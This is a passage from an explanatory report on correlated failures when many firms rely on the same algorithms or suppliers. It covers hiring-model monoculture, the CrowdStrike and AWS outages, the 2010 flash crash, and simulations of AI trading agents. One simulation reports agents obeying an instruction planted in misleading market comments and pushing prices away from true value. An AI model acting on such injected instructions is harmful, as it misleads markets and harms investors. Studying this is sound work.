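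A bank that considers only its own survival is right to diversify. With these numbers, however, the public is better off with different portfolios only if a double failure costs more than six times as much as a single failure. A double failure might cost that much because no healthy bank would be left to lend to the failed banks' customers.

The same could happen if all ten medicine suppliers kept the same backup model. Each would have fewer failures, but the remaining failures would be those that affect both models, and they would stop all ten suppliers at once.

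### People whom every employer rejects

A job applicant may need only one offer, so most of the harm comes from the last rejection, which leaves them with none. Correlated decisions therefore matter a lot to the applicant, even if each employer rejects the same number of people as before.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would receive none, since every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the work, so 20% isn't an estimate of how many the models wrongly excluded.

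Post-training may have made models more likely to reject the same job applicants. This later stage of training teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. At least nine of the ten models turned down the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen independently at random, this would have happened in about 1% of cases.

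Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. Age bias explains much of the difference between groups. After post-training, the rate was 20.1% for applicants aged 45 or over and 14.5% for those aged 35 or under. Each applicant faced only one competitor, so these rates measure how much the models agree, not how many people would fail to find work.

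When firms train a common model on their own hiring records, their data may not remove the errors of the underlying model. Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, tested this with applications from 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at several of eight US firms. They made a separate version of Meta's Llama 2 for each firm. Among applicants the firms had actually called back, the versions tended to wrongly reject the same people. Simpler models with similar accuracy did not. The findings are preliminary, and Llama 2 is an old model.

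The best evidence from real hiring is Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics's screening software, in which 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation. To test whether applying more widely would help, the researchers ran 495 of the vendor's models on 939 people randomly sampled from all applicants. Everyone in the sample got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying only for jobs that attracted similar applicants. In this simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Correlated recommendations could therefore make some people's searches much longer.

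### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture doesn't put more people out of work. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper.) If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one, whether employers use one algorithm or 90. They illustrate this with three applicants and two firms, where every ranking is equally likely. A given applicant misses out in 2 of 6 cases if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of 36 if each firm has its own, so the chance is one in three either way.

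A shared model can even help applicants on average. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half were hired under any system. Hired applicants got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them. A shared model also helped people who couldn't apply widely. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

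In the simulated markets where firms used language models, the firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the newest models. The newest models were more accurate than a random selection, but also more alike. Greater accuracy can therefore outweigh some loss of variety, as it did in the hiring example once the algorithm was right more than 75% of the time.

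Hedden and Raghavan's argument implies that much of a rejected applicant's loss is a transfer, because someone else gets the job and the wages. Counting every lost salary as a social cost would seriously overestimate the harm. But a system that leaves one person without work for a year probably does more harm than one that leaves twelve people without work for a month each, since savings run out and long gaps in employment put employers off. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument depends on a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker for loans, because a bank that rejects a borrower needn't lend the money to anyone else.

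### Outages at shared suppliers

The largest recent failure of a shared supplier involved ordinary software, not AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. The update used 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

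CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The advantage of a shared supplier is that one correction should work for everyone, but most of the crashed machines couldn't download it. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, so the cost of recovery grew with the number of machines.

American, United and Delta all grounded flights on the first morning, so a passenger stranded by one had few alternatives. American and United recovered within a few days, while Delta was still cancelling flights. Some of Delta's passengers could then switch, so part of Delta's loss became a transfer to its competitors.

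The analytics company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Delta put its own loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said that its contract with Delta limited its liability to single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of the loss. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, which might not be subject to the limit. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a case that passengers had brought against CrowdStrike, because he found that the law deregulating airlines ruled out their claims.

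On 20 October 2025, an outage hit Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. Amazon reported that two automated programs that maintain address records got out of sync and left the record for a major database service blank. Other programs could no longer find the database, and many other Amazon services depended on it. Amazon restored the database in under three hours, but the full disruption lasted about 15 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and the AI search company Perplexity, among many others.

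Amazon's standard terms give customers bill credits based on the size of their bill, not on what they lost. A shop that pays $1,000 a month for hosting and loses $20,000 in sales would get $100 from a 10% credit, or 0.5% of its lost sales. Insurance often doesn't help much either, because many policies don't cover the first several hours of an interruption. The analytics company CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million, a range too wide to be much help in working out who bore the cost.

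In both cases, the supplier caused losses for the firms it had contracts with, and then for those firms' customers. Neither total shows how much of the damage arose because so many firms failed at once. Measuring that would require comparing what each firm lost with what it would have lost if its competitors had kept working.

### Shared AI suppliers in finance

Banks and insurers have begun to look for the same problem in AI. Weistroffer (2026) examined it for the European Central Bank in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that banks and asset managers depend on a small group of companies for AI models and cloud services. This can expose them to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, such as checking payments for fraud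 and choosing investments.

The loss from a simultaneous failure may still be smaller if firms use AI for different tasks. If a fault makes one bank block genuine payments and makes a fund misjudge a company's value, the two losses may simply add up. If it makes ten banks block payments on the same day, people can't get round the problem by using another bank. Losses could also grow if several institutions had to sell the same assets at the same time to raise cash, although that is the start of a cascade. The study calls for better data on how financial firms use AI and for stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

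Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on 23 November 2026 about weaknesses shared by AI systems that seem independent. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that the resulting failures could spread across whole industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report separates concentration risk, which comes from relying on the same supplier, from correlation risk, which comes from different systems making similar bad decisions. An insurer with customers in unrelated industries could still receive all their claims at once.

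The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is useful as a list of things to check, but it doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so it can't supply numbers for q, ρ or the loss.

### Estimating the loss

An assessor can start by finding out what substitutes are available. In the medicines example, the assessor would ask hospitals how many days' stock they hold, and ask suppliers how much extra they could deliver if one, three or nine of the others stopped. The losses may not fit a formula as simple as 300 × K². If the remaining suppliers could easily cover for three failures, the loss would stay low up to three and then rise steeply.

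If patients come to harm only when all ten suppliers fail, the correlation between pairs of firms isn't enough to calculate the expected loss. Suppose the firms share one model in half of all years and use ten unrelated models in the other half. If each firm's annual chance of failure (q) is 2%, the correlation between any two firms (ρ) is 0.5 and the chance that all ten fail is 1% a year. But q and ρ could be the same if the firms faced a common level of risk that varied from year to year. Under one standard model of that variation, a beta distribution, the chance that all ten fail is only about 0.2%. To tell these cases apart, the assessor needs to know which firms depend on the same model, because records of past failures will rarely include a year in which all ten failed.

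## How the 2010 flash crash spread, and who paid

One system's action can set off a cascade of responses from others, so firms can suffer a joint loss without sharing a model or making the same mistake. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by about 5% within minutes. No news about the companies explained the fall, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

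Staff at two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied confidential records that identify the account behind each trade. The two studies aren't independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the paper and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

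| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 futures contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price of the contracts drops by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops trading in the contracts for five seconds |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sell for one cent |
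| 3:00 | Most shares are trading in an orderly way again |
| 3:08 | The contracts are almost back to their price before the fall |

### The order to sell

The contracts were E-minis, futures that pay out in cash according to the later level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge. If the market falls, the gain on the futures makes up for some of the loss on the shares.

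*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the manager as Waddell & Reed. The firm wanted to hedge shares it held, and its 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, or $55,000 each. Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. Waddell & Reed left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed.

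For an earlier order of similar size, the same manager had combined human traders with programs that factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours, whereas this time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

Trading volume can rise because many people want to buy, in which case the 9% rule makes sense, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The program responded to rising volume by sending more sell orders (CNNMoney, 2010). If each contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute, those trades would add 0.45 of a contract (9% of five) to its target for the next minute. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the trades would add 1.08 contracts, and the program would sell faster every minute even if nobody else had anything to sell.

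Those numbers are invented, but trading per minute was nearly eight times as heavy during the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery as it was earlier in the day. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were rising.

The mistake was in how Waddell & Reed delegated the task. The firm set no minimum price or minimum time for the sale, and apparently nobody stepped in when the price began to fall quickly. The program did its assigned task correctly, so this was hardly a reliability failure.

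### Fast traders and the missing buyers

High-frequency traders are firms that use computers to buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long. In the first ten minutes, they bought about 3,000 of the contracts that Waddell & Reed was selling, and then tried to sell them. Many of the buyers were other high-frequency traders that were also trying to sell. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms accounted for about 49% of all trading in E-minis, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts.

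Meanwhile, market depth, the quantity of orders waiting to buy or sell near the current price, had almost disappeared. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning. Waddell & Reed's program alone, selling at its average speed up to that point, would have used up those orders in about 23 seconds.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, had a safeguard that automatically paused trading if the next trades would move the price by more than six index points, about 0.6%. It triggered a five-second pause, during which traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to set a new opening price. More buyers came in, and the price started to rise.

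### The spread to individual shares

The selling spread to the stock market through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is more expensive. Traders bought E-minis in Chicago, which helped the futures market by adding buyers, and sold either the shares in the S&P 500 or SPY, a fund that tracks the index.

Many trading firms' computers automatically stopped trading when prices moved sharply. Brokers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent more of those orders to the exchanges. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share if it falls to a chosen price. These orders are meant to limit losses, but once triggered they usually execute at whatever price is available.

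For some shares, the only remaining offers were "stub quotes". Dealers had posted these, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, to meet a duty to quote a price, and never expected anyone to accept them. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

Accenture's shares collapsed more than three minutes after E-minis had started to recover. The five-second pause applied only to E-minis, and it couldn't cancel sell orders that the earlier fall had already triggered.

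### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. More than 15,000 accounts traded on 6 May, the day of the crash. They classed accounts as intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day without building up a large position, if they traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and kept their holdings small relative to their trading. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Because the labels were based only on those three days, an account's behaviour during the crash couldn't affect its label.

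From second to second, high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, while market makers did the opposite. While prices were falling on 6 May, high-frequency traders traded in nearly the same way as on the previous three days. Their combined holdings rarely went above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from these results that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors reducing their positions sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors adding to their positions bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. That left about 34,000 contracts, far more than high-frequency traders had ever held.

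High-frequency traders still made the crash worse, according to the paper, because of how they normally make money. Suppose buyers' orders for only 100 contracts remain at a price of 1,000. High-frequency traders sell to those buyers first, then offer to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If they can buy the contracts back there, they make $1,250 between them, and the slower traders who were waiting at 1,000 take a loss. To protect themselves, slower market makers hold fewer contracts, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large order.

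The records partly support this account. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of such purchases in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On the day of the crash, the 58% share fell to 39% because other traders were making more of these purchases just before prices rose. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't estimate how much this cost market makers because the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data.

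Kirilenko and colleagues made more cautious claims in later versions of their paper. In a 2011 draft, they said that high-frequency traders' responses had exacerbated volatility, and in the 2014 version they said that those responses had contributed to the crash. In the version published in 2017, they emphasised that these traders' behaviour had not changed, but still noted that the traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell significantly further.

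The same trading can do more harm when there are fewer buyers. Selling 2,000 contracts is routine when plenty of buyers are waiting, but by 2:45:28 buyers' orders covered barely half that number. High-frequency traders also resold contracts rapidly, which raised the trading volume that Waddell & Reed's program was following. It is therefore reasonable to say that they made the fall larger, though they did not start it.

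### Other explanations

The market data company Nanex disputed the official account of the large order. It argued that Waddell & Reed's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put less pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen had the firm's own trading data, and an earlier version of their 2019 paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found that about half of the firm's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

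A better objection is that Waddell & Reed was far from the only seller. Its 35,000 contracts were about 42% of the 84,000 that investors sold on balance before the pause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". But without those 35,000 contracts, investors' sales would have roughly matched the 50,000 contracts that other investors bought. The order may therefore have turned a bad afternoon into a crash, although this holds only if everyone else would have traded the same way without it.

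In 2015 US authorities blamed a second trader. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 offences, including spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, so that others will think more people want to buy or sell than really do. Sarao had placed about $200 million worth of sell orders, which his software changed or replaced some 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

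Aldrich and colleagues tested this with a record of every order within ten price steps of the market, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, as Sarao's spoofing would suggest, but the excess was far from the current price. On the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had little or no connection with later price movements. They called it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, though they couldn't rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders. According to the CFTC's complaint, he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but that doesn't settle whether his orders moved the market that day.

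Delayed data may also have frightened buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades started arriving late at about the time the crash began, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to know how much the pause contributed to the recovery. The frantic trading could also have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues called their evidence on the delays preliminary.

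Other researchers emphasise that US trading is split among many exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. A seller of E-minis could then reach only the buyers already in the Chicago market, even if others in New York would have paid more for the same index. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that fragmented trading helped explain the extreme price movements.

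These explanations are largely compatible. A large order is more dangerous when few buyers are waiting, and a fragmented market or late data can leave even fewer. Aldrich and colleagues also thought that a large, badly executed order in an already unsettled market was enough to explain the crash. This account seems the best supported, though nobody can directly test whether the crash would have happened without the order.

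### A cascade without a shared model

The trading programs followed different, fairly simple rules. One sold a fixed share of trading volume, others kept their holdings small, and others bought futures while selling shares. Stop-loss orders triggered sales when the price fell to a set level. Many of these rules were sensible for the firm or investor using them.

Tests of whether AI models give the same wrong answers would therefore miss this kind of risk. An assessor would need to know how each firm's system responds when prices fall, volume rises or data arrive late, and whether those responses would amplify those changes. This is hard to find out because firms usually keep their trading rules secret. Even Aldrich and colleagues, with their detailed data, did not know how the programs worked.

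The crash is weaker evidence about current AI agents. Unlike a fixed 9% rule, a language model told to sell 75,000 contracts might detect that the price was collapsing and request instructions from its owner. It might also rush to sell in the same way as other firms' models. The simulations in the next section test such behaviour.

Financial prices are also unusually easy to reverse. Minutes earlier, Accenture had traded at about $40, so any remaining buyers could see that a price of one cent was a mistake. If a cascade of orders from AI agents sent a region's medicines to the wrong hospitals, correcting the orders an hour later wouldn't bring the medicines back.

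### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from small investors' orders. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades as "clearly erroneous". The chair of the SEC said in early testimony that the cancellations affected 286 securities, and that several options exchanges also cancelled some trades.

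Investors whose trades were less extreme kept their losses. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, many more trades at badly depressed prices were left to stand. If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $16 got it back, while one who sold it for $17 lost $23. *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* (Boulton, Braga-Alves and Kulchania, 2014) describes Procter & Gamble's fall from more than $60 to $39.37, a drop of about a third, well short of the 60% at which trades were cancelled.

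No complete count of these losses seems to exist. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said in September 2010 that the fall had triggered an estimated $2 billion or more of individual investors' stop-loss orders. As an illustration, she calculated that these investors would have lost more than $200 million if their orders had been executed at 10% below the day's closing prices.

Cancelling trades could also create losses. Suppose a dealer bought that $40 share for $15 and immediately resold it for $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the dealer would have to find another share to deliver. Buying it for $40 would turn an apparent $15 profit into a $10 loss. The exchanges chose the 60% limit only after trading had ended, so potential buyers could not be sure during the crash which trades would stand, and this gave them another reason not to buy.

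### What the seller lost

Menkveld and Yueshen conclude that a crash like this can be "extremely costly" for a large seller who trades in one market. E-minis fell by 5.1% between 2:32, when the sale began, and the pause. If Waddell & Reed's program had sold every contract at the lowest price, it would have received about $210 million less than at the 2:32 price. The actual loss must have been smaller, because the program sold many contracts on the way down and more than half of them during the recovery. Each 1% reduction in the average sale price would have cost the firm about $41 million.

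The people who decided how to sell probably bore little of this. A mutual fund belongs to its investors, so they bear its trading losses, while the manager mainly loses future fees. If a manager charges 1% a year and loses $100 million of its investors' money, its income falls by $1 million a year. It may lose more if investors leave, but many of them would struggle to tell how much of a bad month's loss came from one badly executed order. The fund's investors were the manager's customers, and the manager's recovery share for their losses was probably low.

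### Transfers and real costs

CNNMoney reported that the crash briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. That figure is a poor measure of the harm, because shareholders who didn't trade that afternoon had lost almost nothing to the crash itself by 3:08. The market still closed about 3% lower on a day of bad news.

For those who did trade, most losses were transfers. If a stop-loss order sold 100 Procter & Gamble shares at $39.37 and the price returned to $60, the seller lost about $2,060 and the buyer gained the same amount. The seller still had good reason to be angry, especially if the buyer was a professional with a faster computer.

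Some real costs probably remained after prices recovered. Boulton and colleagues studied 29 companies on the New York Stock Exchange whose shares had cancelled trades, and matched each with a similar company that had none. In both groups the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the crash, and dealers offered to trade fewer shares at a time. Options prices showed that investors remained more uncertain for several days. Part of the effect of a wider gap is to transfer money to dealers, but it also discourages trades that would have benefited both sides.

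Boulton and colleagues also found that the 29 companies' shares lost an average of 1.77% over the day of the crash and the day after, after adjusting for the general market and other common influences on share prices. For a company worth $25 billion, about the sample average, that would be roughly $440 million. The matched companies had no significant loss, even though their shares had also become harder to trade, which suggests that worse trading conditions don't fully explain the fall. However, the sample is small, and Europe's debt crisis was getting worse at the time. A lower share price is also a loss of real resources only if the company itself has become less valuable.

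Kirilenko and colleagues thought flash crashes probably do little to stop markets from directing money to productive uses, though such crashes can shake investors' confidence. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US advisers to small investors named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the volatility. Exchanges, brokers and regulators also spent a great deal of staff time cancelling trades and finding out what had happened. The total social cost was probably far below $1 trillion, but nobody has produced a reliable estimate.

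### Who paid for the wider harm

Sarao is the only trader whom US authorities punished in connection with the crash. In 2016 a court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and surrendered profits, and in 2020 he received a year of home confinement. The payments covered several years of spoofing, and the court based them on his profits and offences rather than on other people's losses. According to the CFTC, he made about $879,000 on the day of the crash.

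Regulators did not accuse Waddell & Reed of breaking any rule. High-frequency traders had no duty to keep buying E-minis, and those who sold quickly or switched off their computers protected themselves at little cost. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades but had no scheme to compensate other investors who had sold at low prices.

An investor who sued Waddell & Reed would have faced the rule against claims for pure economic loss. Even without that rule, someone who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 would have had to show how much of the fall in its share price came from the firm's futures order in Chicago. Researchers still disagree about that after years of work with far better data than any small investor had.

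## Whether AI agents set off cascades or damp them

In simulations, AI agents have sometimes kept prices close to their true value and sometimes deepened a crash. The outcome depends on what the agents read, how quickly they act, whether a rule forces them to sell, and whether they can see what other agents have done.

### True and false information

Ross and colleagues, whose panel experiment measured how similarly models trade, also simulated a market in a single asset. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Language-model agents traded alongside random traders, who ignored the asset's value. Each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. The price rose after rounds in which traders bought more than they sold, and fell after rounds in which they sold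 more.

The researchers replaced a growing share of the random traders with agents that all ran the same model, and ran each setup five times. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the agents' share grew. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of their order on general tests of ability. Flash Lite corrected prices best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value.

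In another test, every agent also read eight market comments each round. Ordinary comments that pointed in different directions did little harm. When all eight claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error in all-agent markets reached five to seven times the error in markets with only random traders.

If the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100, an agent that relies on its estimate buys. An agent that accepts the comments concludes that the asset is worth only $92 to $96, so it sells. These agents all make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out as random traders' errors tend to, and each additional agent pushes the price further the wrong way. Only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were ordinary.

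Both results depend partly on the setup. The agents damped price errors partly because the simulation gave them a decent estimate of the true value, which real traders must work out themselves. The misleading comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test shows what happens when agents obey the same bad instruction but provides little evidence of how often they would believe false news. The researchers ran each setup with misleading comments only three times, and both developers have since released much stronger models.

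Newer models may not make markets calmer. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that older models produced fewer price bubbles than people do in earlier studies, but that some language models now form speculative bubbles without any outside shock. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found bubbles in a market with only AI traders. Prompts that suppressed particular biases made those bubbles much smaller, so the owner's instructions may affect bubbles as much as the choice of model.

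### Automatic selling

Agents can also worsen a market fall without getting any facts wrong. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage clients' savings and sell shares automatically when markets become risky. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but many of the simulation's inputs come from real data. The share returns come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. One provider serves 80.5% of clients, which matches the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. The correlation between different providers' views, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues' panel experiment. Kohli had to assume how much of the market AI agents would manage, and used 5% in the main version.

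Half of the agents reduce a client's shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a limit, and 30% halve them once the client has lost 15%. These sales lower prices, which can trigger more sales. If each 1% fall leads to enough automatic selling to cause a further fall of κ%, that fall causes another of κ²%, and so on. For κ below 1, the total is:

**Total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)**

A 4% fall becomes 8% when κ is 0.5 and 20% when κ is 0.8. Kohli calls this amplification the synchronized-liquidation multiplier. κ is proportional to the share of the market that agents manage, so if κ is 0.5 when they manage 5%, it reaches 1 when they manage 10%. The fall then has no limit under the formula.

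The full simulation never got close to that point. It assumes that selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, which matches evidence from real markets. This assumption weakens each new wave of sales. Even when Kohli dropped it, made the selling rules universal and let agents manage 20% of the market, the estimate of κ reached only 0.06, enough to make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time in response to the same price swings, rather than from sales that trigger other sales.

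Kohli compared remedies by how far agents cause the market to fall over five days, using the fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. In the main version, that fall was roughly 1.4% to 2%, depending on the set of runs.

| Change | Effect on the size of that fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| More personal views for each client | 6% larger |
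| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping agents' trading on days of heavy one-way orders | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different settings for their selling rules | 52% smaller |
| Five-day trades, the cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

Diversifying the agents' views did not help because agents with different views mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that prefers Apple to Pfizer sells Pfizer and buys Apple, which leaves the overall market about where it was. The whole market falls when agents sell shares and hold cash, and in this model the automatic rules cause most of those sales. If every agent sells when yearly volatility passes 15%, they all sell on the same day, but the sales spread out if some agents sell at 12% and others at 20%.

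That explanation is sound, but the model almost guarantees the result because its selling rules are the same whichever provider a client uses. If language models decided when to leave the market, changing provider could change the selling too.

Using several providers helps when one of them makes a mistake. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05% at worst when the error affected only the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. An error that reached every provider caused a fall of about 1.2%, however many there were. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that adding agents can't dilute the risk from a model they all share, and they want limits on dependence on any one model. Kohli's results support such limits as protection against one provider's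 errors, but not against automatic selling.

The different settings barely affected how well the agents' own clients did. An adviser therefore has little commercial reason to introduce them, since the benefit probably goes mainly to other people who have to sell during the fall.

### Speed and forced sales

Kohli also compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that works from the same views but reviews each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The agents, which check every client every day and trade at once, caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older advisers did.

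Selling early can also soften a slow decline. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the 39.7% fall in the 20 shares became 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, however, the lowest point was 1.5 points higher than without agents, because prices fell slowly enough for the agents to sell early and start buying back before the bottom.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three recent language models what they would do in 36 market situations, nine times each. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that acted on those answers, alongside investors who buy when the price drops below the true value. Without any agents, a large sale by an outsider, modelled on the one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell 17.3% with 400 agents following DeepSeek's answers and 10.8% with 400 following Gemini's.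 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did not sell merely because the price had dropped, so its agents made no difference to the fall.

The DeepSeek agents reconsidered their positions every four minutes. When they did so every minute instead, the fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because they sold again before other investors had time to buy. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the fall was 13.3%. Speed is harmful here because the agents sell when prices are already falling. By contrast, in Ross and colleagues' market with accurate information, the most aggressive traders did the most good.

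Wang and Saxena also tested two ways of limiting an agent's losses. With stop-loss orders set at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limits. When agents instead stopped trading after a 3% loss, they no longer deepened the outsider's crash. An owner might easily choose the stop-loss anyway, since it limits the loss if nobody else is using one.

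### When investors may run

A fund can fail because its investors expect one another to leave. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, tested how two kinds of AI agent behave in that position. (The paper gives its authors' views, not the bank's.)

In their game, 50 investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them can withdraw $1 now. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay each $1. Suppose the remaining assets then grow by 20%. If nobody withdraws, everyone ends up with $1.20. But an investor who expects the other 29 to withdraw would get only about $0.79 by staying, so it is better to withdraw. Either outcome can therefore happen because investors expect it. If all 30 withdraw, they get $1 each and the other 20 get $0.75. The run costs the investors $15 in total, and $9 of that falls on the 20 who could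 not withdraw.

One kind of agent used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. It played the game 500,000 times and came to favour whichever action had paid better. The researchers then made the fund risky, so that it either doubled its money or paid nothing to those who stayed. Staying was the better choice whenever the chance of success was above 77%, whatever the others did, but the Q-learning agents kept withdrawing until that chance was about 85%. After a default, an agent rated staying lower and chose it less often, so the agent had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call the result a "lose-lose" equilibrium.

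The other kind of agent used a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which calculated the average payoff and tolerated the risk of default. These agents had trouble coordinating when success was between 50% and 77% likely, a range in which everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes. Agents with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some withdrew while others stayed. These partial withdrawals are less damaging than a full run, but they make the fund's losses harder to predict.

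The agents reasoned alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects. In one example, all 30 used the same kind of rule, which was to withdraw if their estimate was below a cut-off, and 16 withdrew. Slightly different information therefore made the total number of withdrawals more predictable, even though the agents still acted differently.

### Copying what other agents do

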